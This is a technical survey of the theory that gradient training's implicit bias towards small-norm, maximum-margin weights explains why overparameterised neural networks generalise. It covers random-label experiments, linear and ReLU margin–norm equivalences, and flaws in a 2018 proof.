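# Implicit norm minimisation as an explanation of why overparameterised deep networks generalise

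## The overfitting puzzle and the norm argument in outline

Implicit norm minimisation is a proposed explanation of why large neural networks predict well. These networks often have many more weights, the numbers adjusted in training, than training examples. Older statistical theory gave good reason to expect them to memorise the examples and fail on new ones, but mostly they do not. From 2018, Tomaso Poggio and colleagues at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the training procedure steers the weights towards solutions with a small norm, a measure of their overall size. On their account, this implicit preference for small weights keeps the predictions good.

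### Networks, losses and two meanings of generalisation

A neural network is a function built in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and every layer except the last then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with three layers computes f(x) = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁ x)), where x might be the pixel values of a picture and σ is the ReLU. If there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the sign of f(x) gives the predicted class and its absolute value roughly measures confidence.

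A loss measures how badly the outputs match the labels. Under the logistic loss, each training example contributes ln(1 + e^(−y f(x))), which is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and repeatedly takes a short step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses only a few examples to compute each step.

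The training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and the test error is the share of new examples from the same source that it gets wrong. A network can classify every training example correctly while its logistic loss is still above zero, in which case gradient descent keeps changing the weights. An interpolant is a setting of the weights that fits every training example exactly. A network with more weights than training examples is overparameterised, and it usually has a great many interpolants.

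"Generalisation" has at least two meanings in this literature. One is a small generalisation gap, the difference between performance on the training data and expected performance on new data. The other is a low test error. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that labels every picture "cat" is wrong 90% of the time on both training and new pictures, so its gap is zero despite its high test error. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, use "generalization error" for the gap. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains "good generalization" as a small gap and, in the same footnote, as good training error together with good test error. Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2018), in *Theory of Deep Learning III*, reserve the word for a third property, the convergence of training error to expected error as the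 number of examples goes to infinity, which they call "of academic importance only" for overparameterised networks. The ambiguity matters little for an interpolant, because its training error is zero and the gap in error therefore equals the test error. It matters more when a theorem bounds the gap for one quantity, such as a loss, and a reader assumes the bound also holds for another.

### The random-label experiment

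Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes, and replaced every training label with one drawn at random, which left no relation between pictures and labels to learn. They trained four networks on both the true and the random labels, using the same optimiser settings. Two of the networks, Inception and AlexNet, are convolutional, which means they slide the same small filters across the whole picture, and the other two are plain fully connected networks. The figures below are for training without weight decay (an explicit penalty on the squared norm of the weights) and without random cropping of the pictures. With the true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy.

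| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted pictures with shuffled pixels, and even Gaussian noise. As the experimenters corrupted a larger fraction of the labels, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

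The number of weights cannot explain this. The small Inception network has about 33 weights per training picture with either set of labels, yet its gap is 14 percentage points with the true labels and 90 with random ones. Any quantity that depends only on the architecture is the same in both cases and so cannot explain the difference. The same is true of Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels on a given sample, when it is computed for every function the network can represent. The experiment comes close to measuring it directly, and the value is near its maximum, so the resulting bound on the gap is uninformative. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* concludes that deep networks lack a simple model class, even in an "effective" sense, yet still generalise on natural data.

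Memorisation needs far fewer than a million weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs on n distinct examples with d input numbers each. The construction uses d weights to project the examples onto a line in a direction that keeps them distinct. It then places n thresholds along the line, one just before each example, and gives each threshold a hidden unit that is zero for every example before it. The first example activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so the equations for the n output weights are triangular and always have a solution. For CIFAR-10 pictures cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the formula gives roughly 102,000 weights.

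Explicit regularisation did not account for the networks' generalisation either. Weight decay raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%. On ImageNet, removing every explicit regulariser lowered accuracy much more, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but this was still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Zhang and colleagues write that all the CIFAR-10 models "still generalize very well" without regularisers, but this overstates the performance of the fully connected ones, which fit every training image and misclassify about half the new ones. Architectures with weight counts of the same order differ by more than 30 points in test accuracy, and a preference for some interpolants over others within one architecture does not obviously explain that gap.

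### Size of weights instead of number

Researchers had suspected for two decades that the number of weights was the wrong thing to count. The older rule came from work such as Baum and Haussler (1988), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, whose bounds call for a number of training examples that grows at least as fast as the number of weights. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, replaced the count with a size. Take a two-layer network of sigmoid units, which have a smooth and bounded response, and let A be a cap on the summed magnitudes of the weights at each unit. With n input numbers and m training examples, the probability of a wrong answer on a new example is at most an error estimate from the training data plus a term of order

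A³ √(log n / m),

up to logarithmic factors in A and m. The number of hidden units does not appear. A network may be as wide as one likes, provided that its weights are small and it fits the training data by a clear distance. The price rises steeply with depth. In Bartlett's conference version, *For valid generalization*, the exponent of A for ℓ layers is ℓ(ℓ+1)/2, which is 3 for two layers and 15 for five. The result also assumes that the learning algorithm has found small weights, and gives no reason why it should. Zhang and colleagues add that it does not cover ReLU networks.

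Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) proposed a possible reason in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of increasing width to convergence on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with no explicit regularisation. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as the networks grew wider than this, although the classical account predicts that they should start to overfit. It fell even when 5% of the training examples had random labels, and a different optimiser, batch conjugate gradient, produced almost the same behaviour. Neyshabur and colleagues suggested that optimisation was implicitly biased towards solutions of low complexity, "for some notion of complexity, perhaps norm", and that extra units help because they make solutions of lower norm available. They said they did not know what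 the complexity measure was.

### The argument in five premises

Poggio's group set out to turn that suggestion into a derivation. *Complexity control by gradient descent in deep networks* (Poggio, Liao and Banburski, 2020) gives the most compact version, restated below.

1. An overparameterised network has many interpolants, and they differ in test error.
2. For classification only the direction of the weights matters, not their overall size.
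3. Gradient training drives that direction towards a minimum-norm solution, or equivalently a maximum-margin one.
4. Among interpolants, a smaller norm means a lower test error.
5. The selection of small-norm interpolants by gradient training therefore explains why overparameterised networks generalise.

Premise 1, that bad interpolants exist, is easy to show. If one adds the test pictures to the training set with random labels and fits everything, the resulting network performs perfectly on the original training set and very poorly on the test set. Neyshabur and colleagues made the stronger claim that the vast majority of a large network's interpolants "would horribly overfit", but they did not measure this. The stronger claim matters because if most interpolants predicted well, there would be little left for gradient descent to explain. "Do networks generalise without the bias of gradient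 descent?" discusses that possibility.

The claim about direction (premise 2) is arithmetic. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c. One can therefore divide each layer's matrix by its norm, call the result V_k, and collect the norms into a single product ρ. The original network's output is then ρ times the normalised network's output. Since ρ is positive, both networks give every picture the same label. The step fails in regression, where the size of the output is itself the prediction. "Minimum norm and maximum margin, from linear models to ReLU networks" uses this rescaling to derive the equivalence in premise 3. The margin there is the smallest value, over the training set, of the label times the normalised network's output, which measures how safely the network classifies its worst example.

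Most of the mathematics concerns premise 3, which has to specify where training ends up. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, points out that optimisation works just as well on random labels, so a proof that it converges may give no insight into generalisation. Under the logistic loss, which reaches zero only at infinity, the weights grow without limit once every training example is classified correctly, and only their direction can converge. Poggio and colleagues argue that it converges to a margin maximiser. They also concede that a deep network has several of these, that the path of training decides which one it reaches, and that in general they differ in test performance. Where training ends up also depends on the loss and the optimiser, so five sections cover the tests of this premise, from "The first argument of 2018: deep networks treated as linear near a minimum"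 to "Other optimisers and single-pass training: which norm, if any".

The 2020 paper gives much less space to the link from small norm to low test error (premise 4). Poggio and colleagues reason that minimum norm implies the best uniform stability, meaning that the learned function changes least when one training example is swapped for another, and that this "suggests minimum expected error". Zhang and colleagues had already objected that uniform stability ignores the labels, and so cannot distinguish a network with 14% test error from the same network with 90%. They also found that a minimum-norm linear fit to MNIST had a norm of about 220 on raw pixels and 390 after a wavelet transform, even though the transform halved the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%. This does not refute premise 4, because it compares fits across two representations of the images and the premise concerns interpolants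 within one, but it does show that the norm is hard to use as a general measure of quality. "From small norm to small test error: what the bounds show" and "When minimum-norm interpolants predict well and when they fail" cover the theory behind premise 4, and "Does the norm predict test error? The measurements" covers the experiments.

Premises 1 to 4 are not enough to establish premise 5. Gradient descent has the same preference for small norms when the labels are random, yet the test error is then 90%, so the preference alone cannot explain generalisation. The argument also requires a fact about the data, that natural labels admit an interpolant of small norm where random labels do not. Neyshabur and colleagues included this condition in their proposal that learning may succeed because a good small-norm representation exists *and* optimisation favours it. The random-label experiments give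 weak evidence for the condition. AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels, as one would expect if memorising noise takes large weights, but the ImageNet network with weight decay still reached 87.81% training accuracy on random labels. Low norm nevertheless remains one of the standard explanations. A notice from LMU Munich (2026) names it, together with flat regions of the loss, as the typical explanation of why networks that can memorise their data still generalise. The section "What the evidence supports" returns to premise 5 after the report tests the other premises.

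### The MIT papers from 2018 to 2026

The group revised the argument several times. The January 2018 memo, which described itself as written at "the level of formal rigor of a physicist", treated a deep network near a minimum of the loss as equivalent to a linear one and applied known results about linear models. A second 2018 memo, *Theory IIIb* by Poggio, Liao and colleagues, continued the series, followed by *Theory III* in March 2019 and *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* in August 2019. The 2020 paper condensed the argument as it applies to exponential-type losses, the family that includes the logistic loss, and MIT News reported it with the message that there is "no magic behind deep networks". The same paper conjectured that networks with more than two layers do *not* reach minimum-norm solutions under the square loss. Between 2020 and 2023 the group nevertheless turned to the square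 loss, adding weight decay and explicit normalisation during training, and made the product norm ρ the quantity that training minimises. In 2025 *Multiplicative Regularization Generalizes Better Than Additive Regularization*, by Dubach, Abdallah and Poggio, penalised that product directly, which is an explicit form of norm control. In May 2026 *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, by Das, Beneventano and colleagues including Poggio, returned to what training does without explicit norm control. It varied the scale of the random starting weights to find out how much of the initialisation survives in the trained network.

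## Minimum norm and maximum margin, from linear models to ReLU networks

The claim that gradient training ends at a minimum-norm or maximum-margin solution (premise 3) began as a result about linear models, which predict w·x, a weighted sum of the inputs, and have no hidden layers. Every step of their training can be worked out by hand. Under the square loss, the starting weights can permanently affect the solution, while under exponential-type losses such as the logistic loss, their influence fades, though extremely slowly. The equivalence between maximum margin and minimum norm also holds exactly for ReLU networks, but it only identifies the best weights and gives no reason to think that training finds them.

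### Least squares from a zero start

Put n training examples with d input numbers each into the rows of a matrix X, with d larger than n, and the n targets into a vector y. Least squares minimises

L(w) = (1/n) ‖Xw − y‖²,

whose gradient is (2/n) Xᵀ(Xw − y). Multiplying Xᵀ by any vector gives a weighted sum of the training examples, so every step of gradient descent adds some combination of the examples to w and nothing else. Weights that start at zero therefore always have the form w = Xᵀa, with one coefficient in a for each example. If descent converges to an interpolant and the examples are linearly independent, then XXᵀa = y. This equation determines a, and the end point is

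w† = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The matrix in front of y is the pseudoinverse of X. Any other interpolant is w† + u for some nonzero u with Xu = 0. Such a u is perpendicular to every example and hence to w†, so ‖w† + u‖² = ‖w†‖² + ‖u‖². Therefore w† is the shortest interpolant. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) concludes from the same argument that any procedure that fits the data and stays in the span of the examples ends at w†, whatever its step sizes.

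For a single example x = (3, 4) with target 5, the interpolants are the points on the line 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 5. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent from (0, 0) goes to (0.3, 0.4), then to (0.45, 0.6), halving the remaining distance at each step as it converges to (0.6, 0.8), which has norm 1. Descent from (1, −1) converges to (1.72, −0.04), which has norm 1.72. Both solutions fit the example exactly, but they differ along the direction (4, −3), which is perpendicular to x. The second starting point has a component of length 1.4 in that direction, and no step changes it because it has no effect on the fit. In general, descent converges to the interpolant nearest to its starting point.

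The leftover component affects predictions. For a new input (4, −3), the first solution predicts 0 and the second predicts 7. Gradient descent on least squares therefore minimises the norm only if the weights start at zero or elsewhere in the span of the examples.

Ridge regression reaches the same solution by a different route. It adds an explicit penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss, and its minimiser is

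w_λ = (XᵀX + λnI)⁻¹Xᵀy = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λnI)⁻¹y.

The first expression is undefined at λ = 0, because XᵀX has no inverse when d exceeds n. The second tends to w† as λ shrinks to zero. In the example, w_λ = (15, 20)/(25 + λ), which at λ = 1 is about (0.58, 0.77) and slightly underfits. Poggio and colleagues open their 2020 paper with this limit and use it as the model for deep networks, in which descent without a penalty behaves like regularisation whose strength has gone to zero. The model is exact for least squares when descent starts at zero, but it fails when descent starts at (1, −1), because the ridge solution does not depend on the starting point.

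Even when training starts near zero, which norm ends up small depends on how the model is parameterised. Suppose we write each weight as a square, wᵢ = uᵢ², and run gradient descent on the u's from tiny, equal, positive values. The step for uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ, so weights that are already larger pull further ahead. *Deep learning* reports that with infinitely small steps and an infinitely small start, if the limit exists and fits the data, it is the non-negative interpolant with the smallest *sum* of weights. In the example this is (0, 1.25), with a sum of 1.25 against 1.4 for (0.6, 0.8), although the model can still represent both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the two cases as instances of one principle, that many interpolants exist and the optimiser determines which one is reached. A deep network also multiplies weights together,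 so a small Euclidean norm of its weights need not imply a small Euclidean norm of anything in the function it computes.

### Exponential-type losses on separable data

In classification, a data set is linearly separable if some w satisfies yₙ w·xₙ > 0 for every example. On such data the norm of w grows without limit under the exponential loss, the sum of e^(−yₙ w·xₙ) over the examples, as it does under the logistic loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to the direction. Let ŵ be the shortest vector that satisfies yₙ w·xₙ ≥ 1 for all n. This is the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), an older classification method that places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example; that distance is 1/‖ŵ‖. For any separable data set, any starting point and any sufficiently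 small fixed step size, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + r(t),

where the remainder r(t) grows at most like log log t, and for almost every data set stays bounded. Dividing by the norm removes the remainder in the limit, so w(t)/‖w(t)‖ tends to ŵ/‖ŵ‖. The result covers smooth decreasing losses with an exponential tail, including the logistic loss, and the paper extends it to several classes.

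Logarithmic growth appears even with a single weight w and one example x = 1. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, gives dw/dt = e^(−w), with solution w(t) = ln(t + e^(w(0))). The gradient shrinks as the weight grows, so reaching w = 10 takes a time of about 22,000 and reaching w = 20 takes about 485 million.

The gradient explains why the direction approaches that of the SVM. It is again a weighted sum of examples, in which example n has weight e^(−yₙ w·xₙ). If the direction has nearly settled and two examples lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary, the nearer one has 2.7 times the weight of the farther one when ‖w‖ = 1, and about 22,000 times when ‖w‖ = 10. Eventually only the closest examples, the support vectors, contribute to the gradient. The growing part of w is then a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, as the first-order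 (KKT) conditions of the SVM problem require. That problem is convex, so a point that meets these conditions is its solution. A full proof must also show that the direction converges. In a deep network the corresponding problem is not convex, and a KKT point need not be an optimum.

The starting point loses its influence because its contribution stays roughly constant while the rest of w grows. How long this takes depends on the size of the starting point. In the earlier example x = (3, 4), now with label +1, suppose gradient flow on the exponential loss starts from (1, −1). The SVM direction is (0.6, 0.8). The perpendicular component stays at 1.4, as it did under the square loss, while the component along (0.6, 0.8) grows like one fifth of the logarithm of time. The weights still point 22 degrees away from the SVM direction at time one million and 13 degrees away at time 10¹². They don't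 come within 5 degrees until about time 2 × 10³³. If the starting point is a hundred times smaller, (0.01, −0.01), the angle at time one million is only a quarter of a degree. The theorem holds for any starting point, but over any realistic training time, how close the weights get to the SVM direction depends largely on starting small, just as closeness to the minimum-norm solution does in least squares.

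Soudry and colleagues prove that these slow rates are essentially tight. For almost every data set, the distance between the two directions shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. They confirmed this on sixteen points in the plane whose SVM solution they knew exactly. Neither adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, nor using stochastic gradient descent made a qualitative difference in this experiment.

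They argue that the slow growth of the margin explains why it pays to keep training after the training error has reached zero. As an illustration they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without explicit regularisation for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set):

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
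| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The norm grows roughly logarithmically, as in the linear theory. The rise in validation loss alongside the fall in validation error also fits the theory, because as the weights grow, the network becomes more confident in its wrong answers on held-out images, and the loss on those images rises like log t even if there are fewer of them. The evidence that longer training helps is weaker. Nearly all the improvement in validation error came while the network was still making training errors, and the last 2,000 epochs, all at zero training error, lowered it by only 0.02 percentage points. Between epochs 100 and 200, validation error had risen by 0.7 points. The run is consistent with the idea that a slowly growing margin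 improves predictions, but it is a weak test of it.

The ridge limit has a counterpart for linear models with logistic-type losses. Rosset and colleagues showed in 2004, as Soudry and colleagues note, that when the strength of an added squared-norm penalty goes to zero, the direction of the minimiser tends to the maximum-margin direction. So for both squared and logistic-type losses, gradient descent without a penalty can converge to the same limit as the penalised minimiser does when the penalty vanishes, though for logistic-type losses this holds only for the direction.

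The two end points are generally different, however. The memo *Theory IIIb*, by Poggio and colleagues, covers both kinds of loss in the linear case and states that "in all cases, the minimum norm solution is the maximum margin solution". This is correct for exponential-type losses but not for the square loss. Take the examples (1, 0) and (3, 1), both with label +1. The SVM requires outputs of *at least* 1, and its solution is (1, 0), with outputs 1 and 3. Least squares requires outputs of *exactly* 1, which forces w = (1, −2). After division by the norm, the SVM solution has a margin of 1 and the least-squares solution a margin of 0.45, because lowering the second example's output to 1 requires a second weight of −2, which increases the norm. The solutions coincide when every training example is a support vector. In the rest of this section, "minimum norm" in classification means, as in the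 SVM, the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

### Margin and norm in a ReLU network

The rescaling behind premise 2 writes the weight matrix of layer k as W_k = ρ_k V_k, where ρ_k is its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and V_k has norm 1. For a network with K layers,

f_W(x) = ρ f_V(x), with ρ = ρ₁ρ₂···ρ_K.

The sign of the output, and therefore the label, stays the same. This scaling property, called homogeneity, requires that the hidden layers have no biases, because a fixed bias would not scale with the weights. *Theory III* allows a bias only in the first layer, where it is the weight on a constant input and counts towards the norm like any other weight.

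Homogeneity makes the raw size of the weights meaningless by itself. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) makes this point about norm-based measures in general. One of the measures it examines is proportional to the product of the layers' squared Frobenius norms, divided by the squared margin of the unnormalised network. In the notation here, that ratio equals 1 over the square of the normalised margin, which is the smallest value of yₙ f_V(xₙ) over the training set. A small norm at a fixed margin is therefore equivalent to a large margin at a fixed norm.

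The proof takes two steps. Let γ be the largest normalised margin that the architecture can achieve on the training set, and assume that γ is positive, which means that some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly. The first step concerns the product norm ρ. If the weights W reach margin 1 on every example, then for the worst example

1 ≤ yₙ f_W(xₙ) = ρ yₙ f_V(xₙ) ≤ ργ,

so ρ ≥ 1/γ. Equality is possible: take unit-norm layers that achieve γ and scale them up until their product norm is 1/γ. The smallest ρ at margin 1 is therefore 1/γ, and only maximum-margin directions attain it.

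The second step brings in the sum of squared norms, the quantity that ordinary weight decay penalises. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the average of K positive numbers is at least the K-th root of their product, with equality only if they are all equal. Applied to the squared layer norms, this gives

ρ₁² + ··· + ρ_K² ≥ K ρ^(2/K) ≥ K γ^(−2/K).

The first inequality is an equality when all layers have the same norm, and the second when the direction has maximum margin. Both conditions can hold at once, since one can distribute the factor 1/γ evenly over the layers. The weights that minimise the sum of squares at margin 1 are therefore exactly the maximum-margin directions, scaled to margin 1 with equal layer norms. The argument also applies to local optima, which are usually the most one can hope for from gradient training. This scaling is continuous, so a direction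 with a larger margin than all its neighbours corresponds to weights with a smaller norm than all neighbouring weights at margin 1.

*Theory III* states the equivalence with ½‖W_k‖² as the quantity to minimise "for all k", but its proof stops at the product ρ and omits the second step. Read literally, the statement cannot be right for two or more layers, because one can make the norm of any layer arbitrarily small by enlarging another, so no setting of the weights minimises all the norms at once. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) had already supplied the missing step in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, using the same inequality to prove that the sum norm and the product norm give the same ranking of functions when each norm is minimised over the ReLU weights that represent a given function.

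### Rescaling and the two norms

For a particular trained network, the two norms can differ greatly. Multiplying the weights of one layer by c and dividing those of the next by c leaves the function and ρ unchanged but changes the sum of squares. For example, the network f(x) = w₂σ(w₁x), with a single training example x = 0.25 and label +1, needs w₁w₂ = 4 to reach margin 1. Choosing w₁ = w₂ = 2 gives the minimum sum of squares, 8, while w₁ = 8 and w₂ = 0.5 gives 64.25. Both networks compute 4σ(x), with ρ = 4 and the maximum margin. If one training method yields a larger sum of squares than another, the difference may therefore reflect only how the methods distribute scale between layers.

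This rescaling does not change the product norm, which is the natural quantity for the MIT group's argument, but the product norm is not a property of the function either. Multiplying a single hidden unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c preserves the function but can change the product norm. Suppose a network has one input and two hidden units, with all four weights equal to 1. Each layer has norm √2, so ρ = 2. Rescaling the first unit with c = 10 changes the incoming weights to 10 and 1 and the outgoing weights to 0.1 and 1. The network still computes the same function, but ρ is now 10.1, about five times as large.

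Minimisation removes this arbitrariness, because the smallest norm over all weight settings that compute a given function depends only on the function and the architecture. The normalised margin of a particular network, however, changes whenever ρ does.

### What a small norm means for the function

For networks with one hidden layer and one input, the smallest norm has a simple description. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, define the cost R(f) of a function f as the smallest value of half the sum of squared weights with which such networks, of any width, can approximate f arbitrarily closely. They leave the biases out of the sum. Their result is

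R(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The integral measures how much the slope of f changes in total from left to right, counting increases and decreases alike. If f has sharp corners, each one adds the size of its jump in slope.

The integral comes from adding up the hidden units. A unit vσ(ux + b) is flat on one side of the point x = −b/u and has a constant slope on the other, so it adds one kink, a change of slope of size |u||v|, to the function. It also adds ½(u² + v²) to the squared-norm penalty. By the same inequality as before, this is at least |u||v|, with equality when |u| = |v|, so the total penalty is at least the total change of slope. The other term in the formula covers functions that are steep but hardly bend. The straight line f(x) = x has no kinks, but ReLU units can only build it as σ(x) − σ(−x), which has a penalty of 2.

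Under this measure, a function can reach any height and still have a low value if it changes gradually, but bending sharply or often raises the value. A triangular bump of height 1 on a base of width 2 has slopes 0, 1, −1 and 0, which gives a value of 4. Ten such bumps in a row give 40, and making each half as wide at the same height doubles this to 80. A network that memorises random labels on closely spaced inputs has to rise and fall in this way, so the intuition that memorising noise takes large weights is correct, at least for networks with one input variable.

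Savarese and colleagues prove that straight-line interpolation between neighbouring training points has the smallest norm of any interpolant, given suitable slopes beyond the first and last points. Other interpolants usually have the same norm. Take the four points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The function σ(x − 1) + σ(x − 2) joins them with straight lines and has two kinks of size 1, so its norm is 2. The single unit 2σ(x − 1.5) also passes through all four points and has one kink of size 2, so its norm is also 2. At the new input x = 1.5, the first function predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 0. Both are minimum-norm interpolants, so the norm gives no reason to prefer either.

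Savarese and colleagues trained networks of 20 and 100 hidden units to fit ten points, using the square loss with a small explicit penalty on the weights. Both networks reached the minimum cost of 4.35, the same as straight-line interpolation, but they computed visibly different functions. Because the penalty was explicit, the experiment shows the effect of norm minimisation but not whether training without a penalty minimises the norm. Soudry and colleagues infer that, since many maximum-margin solutions for nonlinear networks share the same norm, gradient descent probably has further biases that select among them.

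With N training points, some minimum-norm interpolant needs at most N + 1 hidden units. Extra units beyond that width cannot lower the minimum norm further, and they do no harm if training does minimise the norm. This makes precise, for networks with one input variable, the earlier suggestion by Neyshabur and colleagues that complexity depends on the size of the weights and not on their number.

It is less clear how far the description extends to the networks in the MIT papers. Savarese and colleagues warn that penalising or removing the hidden biases would substantially change the result, and the homogeneous networks of *Theory III* have no free biases. With several inputs, the natural generalisation of replacing f″ with the matrix of second derivatives and integrating its size over all of space, suitably normalised, does not give the right cost. Savarese and colleagues found a bump-shaped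 function for which this integral is zero although the true cost is positive. Combinations of such bumps can fit any finite data set, so a network could memorise any such data set while the integral stayed at zero.

*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie and Soudry, 2019) derives the correct expression for functions of d inputs. One raises the Laplacian (the sum of the second derivatives) to the power (d + 1)/2, applies it to the function, integrates the result over every hyperplane, and measures the total size of those integrals. The paper shows that a function has finite norm if it has more than d + 1 derivatives that are integrable over the whole space. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 input numbers, this sufficient condition requires more than 3,073 derivatives. Rougher functions, such as a single ReLU unit, can also have finite norm, but "small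 norm" no longer matches the everyday idea of smoothness as closely as it does with one input.

Adding layers again changes what minimising the norm favours. Savarese and colleagues consider many deep ReLU networks in parallel, with their outputs added together. With L layers, minimising the sum of squared weights amounts to penalising the size of each network's contribution raised to the power 2/L. For two layers this is the ordinary sum of sizes, as with the kinks above. For deeper networks the exponent falls below 1, so one large contribution is penalised less than several small ones with the same total. The paper leaves fully connected deep networks as an open question. In one trial on the ten points, networks with two, three and four hidden layers still found functions that minimise the one-hidden-layer penalty, but Savarese and colleagues call this result anecdotal.

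## The first argument of 2018: deep networks treated as linear near a minimum

In 2018 Poggio's group tried to prove that gradient training finds minimum-norm weights (premise 3) by extending the result for linear models to deep networks. They argued that a deep network trains like a linear model close to the weights where training ends, so the linear result applies there too. Their January 2018 memo worked this out mainly for the square loss, and the June memo, *Theory IIIb*, extended it to exponential-type losses. A first version of the January memo, dated 30 December 2017, had added to the remark about a physicist's rigour that a mathematician's "will come later", but the January version dropped this promise. The proof fails at the step that carries the linear result over to deep networks, and the group had replaced it by 2019.

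### From flat valleys to a linear model

The argument starts with the shape of the loss at an interpolant. Take a network with one output, D weights and N training examples, and write ∇f(xₙ) for the gradient of its output on example n with respect to all the weights. Under the square loss the errors vanish at an interpolant, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, reduces to

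H = 2 Σₙ ∇f(xₙ) ∇f(xₙ)ᵀ.

Each term has rank one, so H has rank at most N. If D exceeds N, at least D − N of its eigenvalues are zero, and the loss is flat to second order in those directions. Poggio and colleagues call such a minimum degenerate. In the network f(x) = w₂σ(w₁x), with one example x = 1 and target 1, the weights that fit the example exactly form the curve w₁w₂ = 1. At the point (1, 1) the eigenvalues are 4 and 0, and the eigenvector for 0 is (1, −1), which is tangent to the curve.

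The next step is to linearise gradient flow, W′ = −∇L(W), near a minimum W*, where a small displacement δ approximately obeys δ′ = −Hδ. The components of δ along eigenvectors of H with positive eigenvalues shrink exponentially, while those along eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues stay constant. For the square loss, this is exactly how a linear model behaves on the D-dimensional inputs ∇f(xₙ), which Poggio and colleagues call "virtual" data.

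Exponential-type losses are harder to handle because their minimum lies at infinity and their Hessian has an extra term, containing second derivatives of f, that virtual inputs cannot reproduce in general. The June memo therefore compares the deep ReLU network with a deep linear network. This still leaves too few free variables to match the two Hessians exactly, so the comparison matches only the signs of their eigenvalues.

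Linearisation drops the higher-order terms, and where an eigenvalue is zero those terms can decide what happens. The Hartman–Grobman theorem gives a condition under which dropping them is safe. An equilibrium of gradient flow is hyperbolic if its Hessian has no zero eigenvalue. Near a hyperbolic equilibrium, the theorem provides a continuous map h, with a continuous inverse, that turns each trajectory of the nonlinear system into a trajectory of the linear one:

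h(W(t)) = e^(−Ht) h(W(0)).

Two systems related in this way are topologically conjugate. Neither loss satisfies the condition, because the square loss has flat directions and exponential-type losses have no finite equilibrium that fits the data. Poggio and colleagues had conceded in December that gradient systems with zero eigenvalues are generally not structurally stable, so a tiny change to the equations can alter their qualitative behaviour.

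To fix this, they added a small penalty λ‖W_k‖² for each layer, which tilts the flat directions and brings the minimum in from infinity. According to the June memo, the equilibrium is then hyperbolic for every λ > 0, so the deep network and its linearisation are conjugate, and "both converge" to their minimum-norm solution as λ goes to zero. The resulting theorem is that each layer reaches its *local* minimum Frobenius norm, the minimum for the valley that training has entered.

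Poggio and colleagues claim this for exponential-type losses but not for the square loss. The linear result depends on the starting point under the square loss but not under exponential-type losses, and earlier training determines where a deep network enters the neighbourhood of W*. In January they had been more hopeful about the square loss. They suggested, without a strict guarantee, that a network that fits its data in few iterations may end up not far from the minimum norm.

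The theorem was meant to show why test error does not rise as a network grows beyond the size of its training set, but the June memo states that it "does NOT explain why such test error is low". Even if the theorem's proof were sound, most of premise 4 would therefore need another argument.

### Where the proof fails

A conjugacy relabels points continuously but need not preserve their norms. For example, the equilibria of the system x′ = −x, y′ = 0 fill the y-axis. The shift (x, y) → (x, y + 1) maps every trajectory to another trajectory of the same system, so it is a conjugacy of the system with itself. But it moves the minimum-norm equilibrium (0, 0) to (0, 1), which has norm 1.

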